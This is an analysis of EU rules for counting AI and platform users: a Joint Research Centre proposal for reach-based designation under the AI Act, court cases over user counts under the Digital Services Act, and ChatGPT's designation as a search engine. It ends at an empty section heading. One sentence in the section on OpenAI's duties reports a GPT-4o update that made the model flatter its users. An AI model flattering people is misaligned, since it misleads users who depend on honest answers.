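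One likely reason for the lack of designations based on reach is that the most popular models already exceed 10^25 FLOP, so their developers have the same duties anyway. Designation would matter for popular models trained with less compute, but the Commission may not know which those are because developers don't have to report how many business users they have. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand regular figures.

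## Tracing use from model to product: the Joint Research Centre study

Before the Commission could designate a model based on its reach, it would need to know how many people in the EU use it. Often no single company knows, because the users are spread across the developer's own app, cloud resellers and downstream applications. In their Joint Research Centre study, Röttger and colleagues propose a way to collect and combine these companies' user counts. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

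### What the study counts

The study's definition of reach covers only direct interaction with a model, so it includes an employee who uploads documents for analysis but not someone who sees an AI-generated picture in an advert.

This definition is harder to apply to AI features inside older products. Pichai (2026) reports in *I/O 2026* that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear in its search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. Someone who searches and gets a summary would presumably count, even if they only wanted a list of links, because they have given an input and received a response. The definition would not cover someone who scrolls through a social media feed that a model has arranged.

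The bias that worries Röttger and colleagues can still reach people this count leaves out. If 20 journalists use a slanted model to write for five million readers, the slant may affect all of those readers, but the user count rises by only 20.

Röttger and colleagues also give examples of bias outside politics, though they don't measure the effects. A model might repeat gender stereotypes when it writes stories, favour American cultural norms, or give people wrong information about climate change. Any reasonably capable language model can do these things. The eight-week experiment on basic income, in which a secretly slanted chatbot barely moved opinion, is a reason to doubt that slight political bias matters as much as they fear, but it didn't test stereotypes or factual errors.

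The study also leaves out people who run a model on their own computer for their own use, on the expectation that they are too few to affect a threshold in the millions.

### The metrics

For an app or website with accounts, the study's metric is the number of registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within time T. For people without accounts, the host counts IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. For an API, the host counts customers who send more than N requests to the model in that time.

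Röttger and colleagues suggest a month for T. They don't fix N, but they want it above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users. The choice of N can greatly change the user count. Suppose that in one month 3 million people send a model one or two requests, 4 million send three to ten, and 2 million send more than ten. The model has 6 million users if N is 2 and 2 million if N is 10.

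The Joint Research Centre study calls IP addresses slightly noisier than accounts, because one person may use several. Everyone in a school or office may also share one address, which would lead to an undercount. For APIs, the study favours counting customers over counting keys, the codes that software uses to identify itself, because one customer can create many keys and a key isn't tied to one model. It also rejects counting requests, because one customer can send any number of them.

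The study rates all three counts as relatively easy to restrict to the EU, which looks optimistic for APIs. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, which offers models from many companies through a single API. They located users by billing address because data on where a request comes from is often imprecise or anonymised, but they warn that a business account may pool activity from several regions. An American company with a million users in Europe could appear in such data as one American customer.

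The same company would add to the undercount that comes from counting API customers. Röttger and colleagues propose getting the missing numbers from the companies that have them, rather than correcting for the undercount with an average number of users per customer.

### Monthly reports from every large host

Under the proposal, every host above a certain size would report to the authority each month, whether or not it developed the models it offers. This would include a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, and a company that runs a model only for its own employees, if it has enough of them. Each report would be a simple table with a row for each general-purpose model and columns for registered users, IP addresses and API customers. The authority would add up the figures for each model.

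The duty to report would depend on how many people use any of a host's general-purpose models, through an app or an API. Röttger and colleagues prefer this measure to revenue or staff numbers. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which they think would cover hundreds of hosts. A covered host would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold.

A separate, much higher threshold would apply to each model's total number of users. The study suggests that reach might become relevant to systemic risk when a model has millions of users. It acknowledges that these figures are guesses, because very little public information exists on the number of hosts or how many people each one serves. It therefore proposes starting the reporting several months before setting the final thresholds.

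The Joint Research Centre study rejects cheaper methods of measuring use. It treats download counts and other public signs of popularity as too far removed from use. It rules out surveys because most people don't know which model they are using, let alone which version. A survey would also need a large sample in every member state, repeated often enough to follow changes in use.

### An invented example

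Suppose a developer offers a model in its own app, which has 3 million users in the EU. A cloud company resells access to the model to 5,001 API customers, of which 5,000 are individual programmers and one is a language-learning company whose product has 2 million users. The figures are invented, and everyone in the example sends more than N requests a month.

Some people use the model in more than one way. Of the language learners, 400,000 also use the developer's app, as do 3,000 of the programmers.

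| Source of the report | Number reported | People not already counted above |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Cloud company's API | 5,001 | 2,000 |
| Language-learning product | 2,000,000 | 1,600,000 |
| **Total** | **5,005,001** | **4,602,000** |

The API count greatly understates how many people use the model. It includes only 5,001 customers, while 2,005,000 people use the model through the cloud company, about 400 times as many. If the authority added only the API count to the number of people using the developer's app, it would get about 3 million and miss a third of the model's users.

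Including the language-learning company's report brings the total to about 5 million, which is 9% too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from people who use both products. Counting the company itself as an API customer, on top of its 2 million users, adds only one to the total.

Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. They are right about the extra API customer, but overlap between products can be substantial. If half of the language learners also used the developer's app, the total would be 25% too high. The error would matter most for a model close to the threshold. In the original example, the model would cross a threshold of 5 million users although only 4.6 million people use it.

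The authority could still use such figures. If every host reports accurately, the true number lies between the largest single report and the sum of all the reports, here 3 million and 5 million. That is above a threshold of 2 million and below one of 10 million. For a threshold between 3 million and 5 million, the authority would need to estimate how many users were counted by more than one host. A survey could help, because people know which products they use even if they don't know which models those products run on.

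### How much use runs through APIs and resellers

Companies publish token counts more often than they publish the number of people who use a model through an API. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes. According to Pichai, Google processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, and its APIs handled about 19 billion a minute. The API rate comes to roughly 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of the total if the total includes the APIs. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October the API figure had risen 40% in three months, to close to 32 billion a minute.

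A few customers account for a lot of this traffic. More than 375 of Google's cloud customers each used over a trillion tokens in the year to May 2026, while 8.5 million developers a month were building with its models. A count of API customers would give each of these large customers the same weight as a student working on a small project.

OpenAI, too, has far more app users than API customers. OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, 4 million developers who had built with its technology, and 6 billion tokens a minute going through its API. Some of those developers were building products with large audiences of their own, which the user and developer counts don't measure.

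Models can also reach products through resellers. Amazon and Google both sell Anthropic's models through their cloud marketplaces, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

The OpenRouter study looks more closely at one intermediary, which offered over 300 models from more than 60 providers. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens over about two years. By late 2025, open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's traffic. The platform is small compared with Google, whose APIs would process 100 trillion tokens in less than four days at their May 2026 rate. Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter a representative lens on how people use language models, but its mix may differ from the rest of the market because it attracts customers who want to compare and switch models.

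These token figures cannot be converted into a number of people. A programmer who gives a model a large body of code may use more than 20,000 tokens in one request, while a short question to a chatbot uses very few. The figures suggest that API traffic is too large for a regulator to ignore, and that the regulator would have to ask the companies at the end of the chain who is using their products.

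### Apps that switch between models

The study assumes that a host knows which model each person used. This is harder to know when an app routes requests, using software to pick a model for each one, for example to send easy questions to a cheaper model. Sacra's investor research, *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, describes routing as a standard feature of products such as the coding tool Cursor and the data platform Databricks.

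When an app routes requests among several models, the count can miss people who use it regularly. Suppose N is 10 requests a month and an app spreads each person's requests evenly across five models. Someone who sends 40 requests a month sends eight to each model and counts as a user of none of them, while someone who sends 60 sends 12 to each and counts as a user of all five. If a million people use the app, each model could gain a million users or none, depending on whether each person sends 60 requests or 40. The authority could avoid this by applying N to a person's use of the whole app and counting them as a user of every model that answered them, but this would bring back some of the one-off use that N is supposed to exclude.

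The necessary records may also be split between companies. OpenRouter logs the model and provider for each request, but if the request comes from another company's app, that company knows which person sent it. To report users per model, the app company would have to keep the routing information and match it to its accounts. Röttger and colleagues say hosts probably track the relevant figures already, which is plausible for total users but less so for users per model.

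Shared accounts create the opposite problem, because two companies can identify the same person. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference, reports that in September 2026 the company began letting people log in to 16 partners' products with ChatGPT and use their ChatGPT allowance there. If OpenAI and a partner both reported these people, the authority would count them twice. A rule that only the company running the product reports them would solve this.

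### Frequent new versions

Röttger and colleagues count users of a specific model, such as a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, because the AI Act regulates models rather than services like ChatGPT. But people may keep using the same service for years while the models behind it change every few months. In 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 together as its latest models, and in September it added GPT-6.1 Sol.

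Suppose the threshold is 5 million users and a chatbot has a steady 8 million. If half use the old version and half the new one, neither version reaches the threshold. If everyone switches on the same day in the middle of the month, each version may have 8 million users that month. And if the Commission takes six months to designate a model, most of its users may have moved to a successor by then.

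The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of one model's life, so the authority could count an original model and its later updates together. This would solve part of the problem, but hosts would have to report which versions belong together, and they would need that information from the developer. A successor trained from scratch would still start with a count of zero, even if it took over all of the old model's users in a week.

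New models can also gain users quickly. On OpenRouter, models from the Chinese company MiniMax went from no traffic to a substantial amount within a quarter. Two DeepSeek models handled more than half of the platform's open-weight traffic in late 2024, but a year later no open-weight model had more than 25%. Monthly reports are frequent enough to follow changes like these, but designations are not, because a developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

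### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, often by using other software. Google's Gemini Spark, for example, runs around the clock on Google's servers, even when its user's laptop is closed. In September 2026, OpenAI also released agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities", according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

When a personal agent has one owner, people are still easy to count, but a threshold of N requests no longer identifies regular users. A person might ask an agent once to plan a holiday, and the agent might send 60 requests to a model while it compares flights and hotels. If N is 10, this one instruction makes the person a regular user. Counting people's instructions, or the days on which they give them, would be closer to what Röttger and colleagues want to measure.

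This probably affects a growing share of use. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that the typical request on OpenRouter is now a step in an agent's work rather than a simple question. They couldn't read the conversations, so they inferred this from longer requests and more frequent tool use. Programmers are also probably more common among OpenRouter's customers than in the general public.

Business agents are harder to fit into the study's definition. If an insurer's agent reads 200,000 claims a month without anyone operating it, the API host has one customer to count. The claimants don't count as users because they don't interact with the model directly. But if the agent emails them questions and responds to their answers, they give it inputs and get responses. They have no accounts with the insurer's AI supplier and may not know they are dealing with AI. The insurer could count them from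 its own correspondence, but would do so only if the reporting rules required it.

### Companies that won't disclose their users

A business may not want to tell its model supplier how many users it has, especially if the supplier sells a competing product. The proposal avoids this problem by having the business report to the authority instead. Finding businesses that should report but don't is harder. If neither reports, the authority can't tell a company with a million users from one with a hundred, and New York's earlier AI rule showed that many companies may disclose nothing when they decide for themselves whether a law covers them.

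API hosts could help by naming their largest customers. This would give the authority a list of companies to ask, although heavy traffic doesn't prove that a company has many users, since a small team of programmers can generate a lot of it. The authority would still miss small hosts. If 300 products built on the same model had 4,000 users each and the reporting threshold were 5,000, the authority would miss up to 1.2 million of the model's users.

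Confidential reports would also make it hard for the developer to check the figures used to designate it. It could be designated because of figures that came mostly from other companies, some of them competitors, and it would have no records of its own to compare them with. With a compute threshold, the developer holds the relevant data itself. Before relying on a total, the Commission would probably have to show the developer enough of the underlying figures to challenge them, which may reveal what the hosts wanted to keep private.

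### Cost and legal authority

Röttger and colleagues call a reach criterion technically plausible, but they don't weigh its drawbacks or say whether the EU should adopt one. The drawbacks they mention include the burden on more developers, the risk of a diluted focus and the strain on regulators. They also say that some governments regard bias as a social or political matter and not a technical safety issue, so rules aimed at it could be more contentious.

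The most popular models already exceed the compute threshold, so a threshold of several million users might bring in only a few more developers. Regulators would need monthly reports from hundreds of hosts to identify them. The reports could still be worthwhile because they would also show where people use the models that the Act already covers, but needing so many reports to find a few developers would weaken the study's claim that the reporting burden would be minimal.

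The study leaves open whether the AI Act permits such reporting, and it obscures part of the difficulty by using "provider" more broadly than the Act does. The study applies the word to anyone who makes a model available to users, while the Act defines a model's provider as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 91 allows the Commission to request information from the provider in this narrower sense. In the invented example, the Commission could ask the developer about the 3 million people who use its app, but it probably couldn't use Article 91 to demand monthly figures from the language-learning company, which has the other 2 million users.

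## Counting users under the Digital Services Act: Zalando, Amazon, Meta and TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines to publish regular user figures, while it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand them. The Commission used the DSA figures to make its first designations in April 2023, and several companies have since challenged their designations or fees in court. Their cases show how a trigger based on user numbers works when companies have a reason to dispute the count.

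### The 45 million threshold

A platform or search engine falls in the DSA's strictest class if it averages at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population, over six months. Recipients are, roughly, the people who use a service or see its content. The Commission must designate any service that reaches this threshold, even if the company argues that the service is harmless, whereas the AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users is only one factor for the Commission to weigh.

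The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025), which decided Amazon's case, lists the obligations of a designated company. The company must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service and pay for an independent audit. It must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish an archive of its adverts, give researchers some of its data and pay the Commission a yearly fee. Systemic risk in the DSA means risk to society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, public health or children, and is unrelated to how capable a model is.

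Companies have had to publish their user figures at least every six months since 17 February 2023, according to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). They publish the figures on their own websites or apps and don't have to send them to the Commission unless it asks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *DSA European Commission publishes guidance on requirement to publish user numbers* (2023) explains. The Commission doesn't have to accept the published figures, since Article 33(4) also lets it rely on figures that it or a national regulator has requested, or on "any other information available".

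A service that drops below 45 million users can expect to keep the extra duties that come with designation for at least 16 months. The European Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, in May 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*, Stripchat had requested this, and its user count had stayed below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. The extra duties ended four months later. Stripchat still has the general duties that apply to smaller platforms.

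### Who counts as an active recipient

Under Article 3(p), anyone who asks a platform to host information or is exposed to information on it counts as a user. Recital 77 adds that a person can engage with a service without clicking, commenting, sharing or buying. According to Allen & Overy's *The European Commission publishes guidance on DSA*, this includes someone who scrolls through an online shop's search results without logging in.

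The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, applied this definition strictly in Zalando's case. As the law scholar Marie-José Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, the court ruled that a company can't leave people out of its user count because they have no account, bought nothing, refused cookies, used the app or were inactive for a while. It can leave out accidental visits in which the person saw none of the hosted content.

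A person who looks at one page of a DSA platform in a month is an active recipient for that month. The DSA's count is therefore much wider than the one Röttger and colleagues propose for AI models, which would include only people who send a model more than a set number of requests.

Companies should also remove bots where possible and avoid counting the same person twice. But the Commission's guidance doesn't permit them to track people for this purpose, so they can't always tell when the same person visits from a phone, a laptop and an office computer.

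They also have to decide how long a visit must last to count. The court noted that the minimum can range from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service and how people use it. The choice could determine whether a service is in the class. If 20 million of a site's 60 million monthly visitors leave after 3 seconds but before 45, the site has 60 million active recipients with the shorter minimum and 40 million with the longer one.

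### Zalando: 83 million or 30 million

Zalando is a German online shop for clothes and beauty products. It sells its own stock and, through its Partner Programme, lets outside sellers offer their products on its site. Only the Partner Programme is an online platform under the DSA, because it is the only part of the site where Zalando hosts information from others. Zalando argued that the Partner Programme didn't qualify either, since Zalando edits the sellers' descriptions and pictures, but the court rejected this because the information still comes at least partly from the sellers.

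In early 2023 Zalando reported that about 83.3 million people in the EU used its site each month, according to Courthouse News' *Court compels online fashion giant Zalando to follow EU's toughest digital rules* (2025). It said that only about 30 million of them should count. It got this number by scaling its audience by the Partner Programme's share of the value of sales, which must have been about 36%:

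**83.3 million × 36% ≈ 30 million**

The Commission used the full 83.3 million and designated Zalando in April 2023. Zalando sued, and on 3 September 2025 the General Court ruled for the Commission.

Zalando's method fails because a share of sales is not a share of people. Someone who looks at a partner's shoes and then buys a coat from Zalando has been exposed to the partner's information, although the partner earned nothing. To see how much this matters, suppose that 36% of the product pages on the site belonged to partners and that each visitor opened pages at random. The number of people who saw at least one partner page would depend on how many pages each person opened:

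| Product pages opened per visitor | Share who saw a partner page | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 30 million |
| 2 | 59% | 49 million |
| 3 | 74% | 61 million |
| 5 | 89% | 74 million |

If visitors chose pages at random, Zalando's figure would be right only if each visitor opened a single page. With two pages each, the platform would have more than 45 million users, the Act's threshold. Real shoppers don't choose at random, and some may have looked only at Zalando's own stock, which would lower the estimated number of users.

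The threshold is 54% of 83.3 million, so Zalando needed to show that about 46% of its visitors had seen nothing from a partner, but it couldn't. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site used one page with the same text and pictures for both sellers. Shoppers learned the seller's name only after choosing details such as a size. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen partners' information from those who hadn't, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

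The ruling lets companies count only part of their audience if they have a reliable way to do it (A&L Goodbody, *Zalando v Commission*, 2025). WhatsApp can do this because its Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to a large audience, is separate from private messaging. It reported about 46.8 million monthly users of open channels in the second half of 2024, leaving out people who only send messages, according to Brussels Signal (2025). In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp a very large online platform because of Channels (Lacourt, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*, 2026).

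Zalando also challenged the rule itself, arguing that "active recipient" was too vague and that companies were using different methods, so some would overestimate their numbers and others would underestimate them. The court accepted that the definition leaves room for judgement but said this was necessary because it covers services as different as social networks and shops. If other companies were counting badly, in the court's view, that was mostly a failure to follow the law rather than a flaw in it. The Commission had never used its power to set a common method, but the court said this didn't make the rule unlawful either. Each company must choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate its number of users.

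Zalando's last argument was that user numbers can't be used to identify dangerous platforms, and that legislators should have used a qualitative test based on what a service does. After the ruling, Zalando said that its "highly curated business model" presents no systemic risk. The court seemed to accept that some kinds of platform are riskier than others, and compared marketplaces with social media. But it found that a threshold based on users was justified because sellers can use a marketplace to offer dangerous or illegal products to a large part of the EU's population. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

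### Amazon: size as a proxy for risk

Amazon never disputed its numbers. In February 2023 it reported only that its shop had more than 45 million recipients, and the Commission now lists 181.3 million. Amazon argued that the rule violated its rights, including its freedom to conduct a business, because large marketplaces don't cause systemic risks.

The General Court agreed that the duties interfere with that freedom, since they can be expensive and can force a company to reorganise its work. But EU courts give legislators wide discretion over complex economic and social choices, so Amazon had to show that the threshold was "manifestly inappropriate", which is much harder than showing that another test would be better. The court dismissed Amazon's challenge on 19 November 2025.

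Amazon argued that banks form a system because they lend to one another, so the failure of one can bring down others, whereas a problem at one online shop doesn't spread to the next. The court replied that the DSA uses "systemic" differently, to cover risks that could affect a significant part of the population, whether or not the platforms are connected.

Amazon also argued that illegal products are more likely to appear on small marketplaces, because large ones have a reputation to protect. That may well be true, but the court didn't decide the question. It noted that Amazon had admitted illegal products could appear on marketplaces, and that a larger audience means more people can buy them. A large marketplace can therefore endanger more people than a small one, even if each customer is safer there.

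Amazon argued that adverts and comments on its site are about products, so they pose little risk to elections or public debate. The court answered that Amazon's own terms for advertisers ban political campaigning, religious advocacy and discriminatory content, which would be unnecessary if nobody could use adverts that way.

Amazon also argued that legislators could have used a qualitative test, either by examining each service, as EU telecoms law does, or by treating the user count as a presumption that a company may rebut, as the Digital Markets Act does. It said the extra work for the Commission would have been modest because so few platforms are large enough to qualify. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the law and rejected them because case-by-case decisions would be slower, more costly and less certain. Amazon didn't dispute the extra time and cost,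 and the court said that such decisions would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needs for supervision.

The Commission designated Amazon only 67 days after the company published its user figure. If the Commission had needed to prove that Amazon's shop was dangerous, the process could have taken much longer, and Amazon would have had far more to contest. The drawback of relying on user numbers is that a careful company gets the same duties as a careless one of the same size. This problem is a little smaller in practice because a company with a low-risk service should have fewer risks to reduce, though it still has to pay for the assessment and the audit.

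The judgment holds that the EU may use size as a proxy for risk, but it does not establish that size is the best proxy. Amazon said it would appeal, according to AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025).

### Meta and TikTok: who sets the counting method

The European Commission also charges designated companies for the cost of supervising them, and sets each fee in proportion to the service's number of active recipients. The fees came to €54.8 million in 2025, according to the Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

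When the Commission set the first fees in November 2023, it didn't trust the companies' user figures enough to compare them, because the companies had used different methods and sources and some wanted their data kept confidential. It bought estimates from two analytics firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service and attached a description of that method to each fee decision. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued. TikTok said the Commission should have used the companies' own figures and asked for more information if it had doubts.

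On 10 September 2025 the General Court allowed the estimates but annulled the decisions. In TikTok's case, the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (First Chamber, Extended Composition)* (2025) explains that the rules on fees list the same three sources of information as Article 33(4) and don't rank them, so the Commission could choose outside estimates over a company's own count. The Commission also had good reason to apply one method to every service, because the fee depends on each service's size relative to the others.

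That reasoning works better for fees than for designation. Suppose two services, each with 100 million users, split a fee of €10 million. If an analytics firm overestimates both by half, each still pays €5 million. If it overestimates only one, that service pays €6 million and the other pays €4 million. A consistent error therefore doesn't change the fees, but it can change which services are designated, because the threshold is fixed. The same overestimate would put a service with 35 million users at 52.5 million, and the Commission would designate it.

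The Commission lost because it had attached the method to individual fee decisions, while the DSA requires it to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act. A delegated act is a set of general rules that the Commission writes under powers granted by a law. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect. The Commission had avoided this scrutiny by using fee decisions instead. The court added that "active recipients" must have the same meaning throughout the DSA, whether the Commission is setting a fee or designating a service.

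The fee rulings are hard to reconcile with the Zalando ruling of a week earlier. The Commission can designate services without a common counting method, but it can't charge them for supervision without one. Garot argues that the fee rulings in effect oblige it to adopt a single method for both purposes. She credits another scholar, Martin Husovec, with pointing out that the Commission's own proposal for the DSA would have required it to set a method, but the final law made this optional.

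### No common method by December 2026

The Commission does not appear to have adopted the delegated act by early December 2026. Whether it is late depends on when the period for adopting the act began. Garot says the court gave the Commission a year from the date of the judgments, which would have ended on 10 September 2026. Under the TikTok judgment, the period can't exceed 12 months from the day the judgment "becomes final", and until then the annulled fee decisions stay in effect.

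The judgments aren't final while an appeal is pending. The Commission appealed in Meta's case on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and it has appealed in TikTok's case too. The Court of Justice doesn't appear to have ruled on either appeal, so the 12 months probably haven't begun.

In February 2026, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* that the Commission had made the method for counting users a lower priority. On 4 December it asked the public for evidence for a review of the DSA, which it aims to finish by November 2027. The review covers which services fall under the law, but the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* doesn't list user counting as a topic.

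By the end of March 2026, eleven cases about fees were pending, including the Commission's two appeals. Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat have also sued over their fees. If the Commission loses its appeals, it will have a year to write a method for counting users, which would probably have to work for designations as well. If it wins, companies may continue to choose their own methods for years.

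### The incentive to report a low number

A company that counts its own users has a strong reason to stay below 45 million, because all the extra duties arrive at once. A platform with 44.9 million recipients avoids the audit, the advert archive and the fee, while one with 45 million gets all of them. How much the choice of method matters depends on how far a service is from the threshold:

| Service | Reported monthly recipients in the EU | Cut in the count that would reach 45 million |
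|---|---|---|
| Amazon Store | 181.3 million | 75% |
| Zalando | 83.3 million | 46% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 21% |
| WhatsApp Channels | 46.8 million | 4% |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 3% |

The figures for Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated in August 2026 at the same time as ChatGPT, come from *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026). Requiring a slightly longer minimum visit to count someone as a user could have kept Roblox out of the class, but no plausible counting method would have excluded Amazon or ChatGPT.

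Pornographic sites have the most discretion in counting their users, because many of their visitors use private browsing. One site told Brussels Signal that it couldn't detect such visitors and would count their repeat visits as new people, so it would have to guess how much to reduce its count, dividing by anything from one to three. A site might identify 30 million visitors and record another 30 million apparent visitors in private browsing. If each of those is a different person, the site has 60 million recipients. If each person appears three times, it has 40 million. Both totals are guesses, but only the higher one exceeds the Act's threshold of 45 million and so leads to an audit.

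Pornhub first reported a number below the 45 million threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Adult content sites maneuver to escape VLOP designation under EU’s DSA*. The Commission rejected it and designated the site, and Pornhub's challenge was still pending in mid-2026. In early 2025, Pornhub and another site, XVideos, again published figures below the threshold. A low figure may be correct or manipulated, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

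Stripchat's operator, Technius, has asked the General Court to annul the 2023 decision that designated the site, which would go further than ending the designation. Technius argues that newer data show the site never belonged in the class, MLex reported. In *EU Court of Justice*, the human-rights group ARTICLE 19 supports the Commission, which it says has a responsibility to investigate any platform's attempt to avoid designation.

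The General Court has responded to these incentives by treating underestimates as worse than overestimates. In the Zalando case it said that overestimating doesn't matter for designation, because designation depends only on whether a service has passed the threshold, whereas underestimating defeats the law's purpose. This is clearly right for Zalando or Amazon, since neither would get any extra duties if its count rose by 10 million. It's less convincing for a service with 42 million real users that reports 46 million because it can't remove duplicates. That service would bear all the burdens that the court recognised in Amazon's case without the audience that justifies them.

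The asymmetry is still reasonable as long as companies do the counting. A company that thinks its number is too high can use its own data to look for a better method. If the number is too low, the company has no reason to correct it, and the Commission may never find out. The asymmetry is harder to justify if the Commission relies on outside estimates, because the company can't fix an analytics firm's mistakes and may not be able to see how the firm made them.

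Outside estimates are also harder to get for AI models than for platforms. An analytics firm can estimate how many people open an app or visit a website, but it usually can't tell which model the app or website uses. For a model that reaches people through other companies' products, the Commission would have to rely on the companies' own records and would be less likely to catch a company that underreported its users.

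## ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and AI inside designated platforms

ChatGPT's user count was far above the DSA's threshold, so the hard question was how to classify it. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. OpenAI had declared an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function. Rijo reports that this is more than Bing's 119 million but far fewer than Google Search's 364 million. Schumacher noted in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (2026) that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to fall under the law.

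The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission didn't explain what the service is besides a search engine, or whether the extra duties apply to that part of it.

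### What OpenAI must do from January 2027

OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, and the Commission gives the deadline as January 2027. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the end of November, but that is only three months after notification. OpenAI will then have the same duties as providers of other designated services, including an independent audit and a yearly risk assessment, which must cover users' mental well-being. Fines can reach 6% of global turnover.

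OpenAI must also assess new features before release if they are likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. This duty suits AI well, but it's unclear which changes trigger it. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 added no feature that a user would have noticed. Exempting all model updates would miss changes like that one, but requiring an assessment for each would mean 17 a year for a company that updates its model every three weeks. Slaughter and May's lawyers say that AI companies have little guidance to draw on.

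Researchers get two rights to data, as Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). They can use publicly accessible data on the service, which on a social network means millions of posts. This right is much less useful for ChatGPT because its conversations are private. Vetted researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks. They could ask, for example, how often ChatGPT gives bad answers to people who mention suicide, a figure OpenAI hasn't published. Such requests may not succeed, at least at first. Rijo reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that the applicants withdrew six.

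OpenAI must also publish an archive of its adverts. It began showing adverts in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, and at first chose them by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and the type of device. The archive has to give each advert's content, advertiser, targeting and the number of people it reached, and OpenAI must keep the entry for a year after the advert last ran.

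### Why 159 million users were not enough

The DSA's threshold applies only to online platforms and online search engines. A companion chatbot that didn't search the web or let users publish anything could have 100 million users in the EU and probably still fall outside the strictest class. So when OpenAI first reported a number above the threshold, in October 2025, the Commission had to decide whether either category fitted ChatGPT. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said language models could fall under the DSA, but only after analysis on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. The Commission was still assessing the matter in April 2026, as Brandstätter reported in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (2026).

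Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format" in which they can find related information.

ChatGPT with web search fits most of the legal definition of an online search engine fairly easily. According to Lorente and Gardhouse in *Between search and platform* (2026), it uses outside search companies as well as material from OpenAI's partners, and website owners can opt out with the same kinds of tags that they use for Google. They argue that these opt-outs don't disqualify ChatGPT, because the definition only requires a service to search all websites "in principle", and Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. A written answer with links also fits the definition, which allows results in any format.

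The AI Act, a separate law, supports this reading. According to its Recital 119, a search engine can be provided using a chatbot that searches the web, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces "a single output that combines different sources of information". This closely matches ChatGPT's search function. But recitals aren't binding, and this one applies only "to the extent that" a chatbot performs searches. It helps the Commission's case for the part of ChatGPT that searches but, if anything, weakens the case for treating the rest as a search engine.

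When Verfassungsblog published *Searching for Answers* in February 2026, no court had applied Article 3(j) to generative AI. *Searching for Answers* argues that the Commission should look at what a service does rather than how it works, as it had recently done with the term "provider" in a decision against X. The Commission took a similar approach under the Digital Markets Act in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, it decided that a chatbot that searches the web can get Google's search data if the chatbot counts as a search engine under that law.

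ChatGPT fits less well with the requirement that a search engine be an intermediary service. The DSA lists three kinds: services that transmit information, services that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store information that users provide, at the users' request. It doesn't say which kind a search engine is. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is a hosting service, because it stores people's queries to personalise their results. That is a stretch for someone who types in a question without logging in and isn't asking for anything to be stored. But the same difficulty applies to Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, so it is a weak reason not to designate ChatGPT.

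### Whether ChatGPT is also a platform

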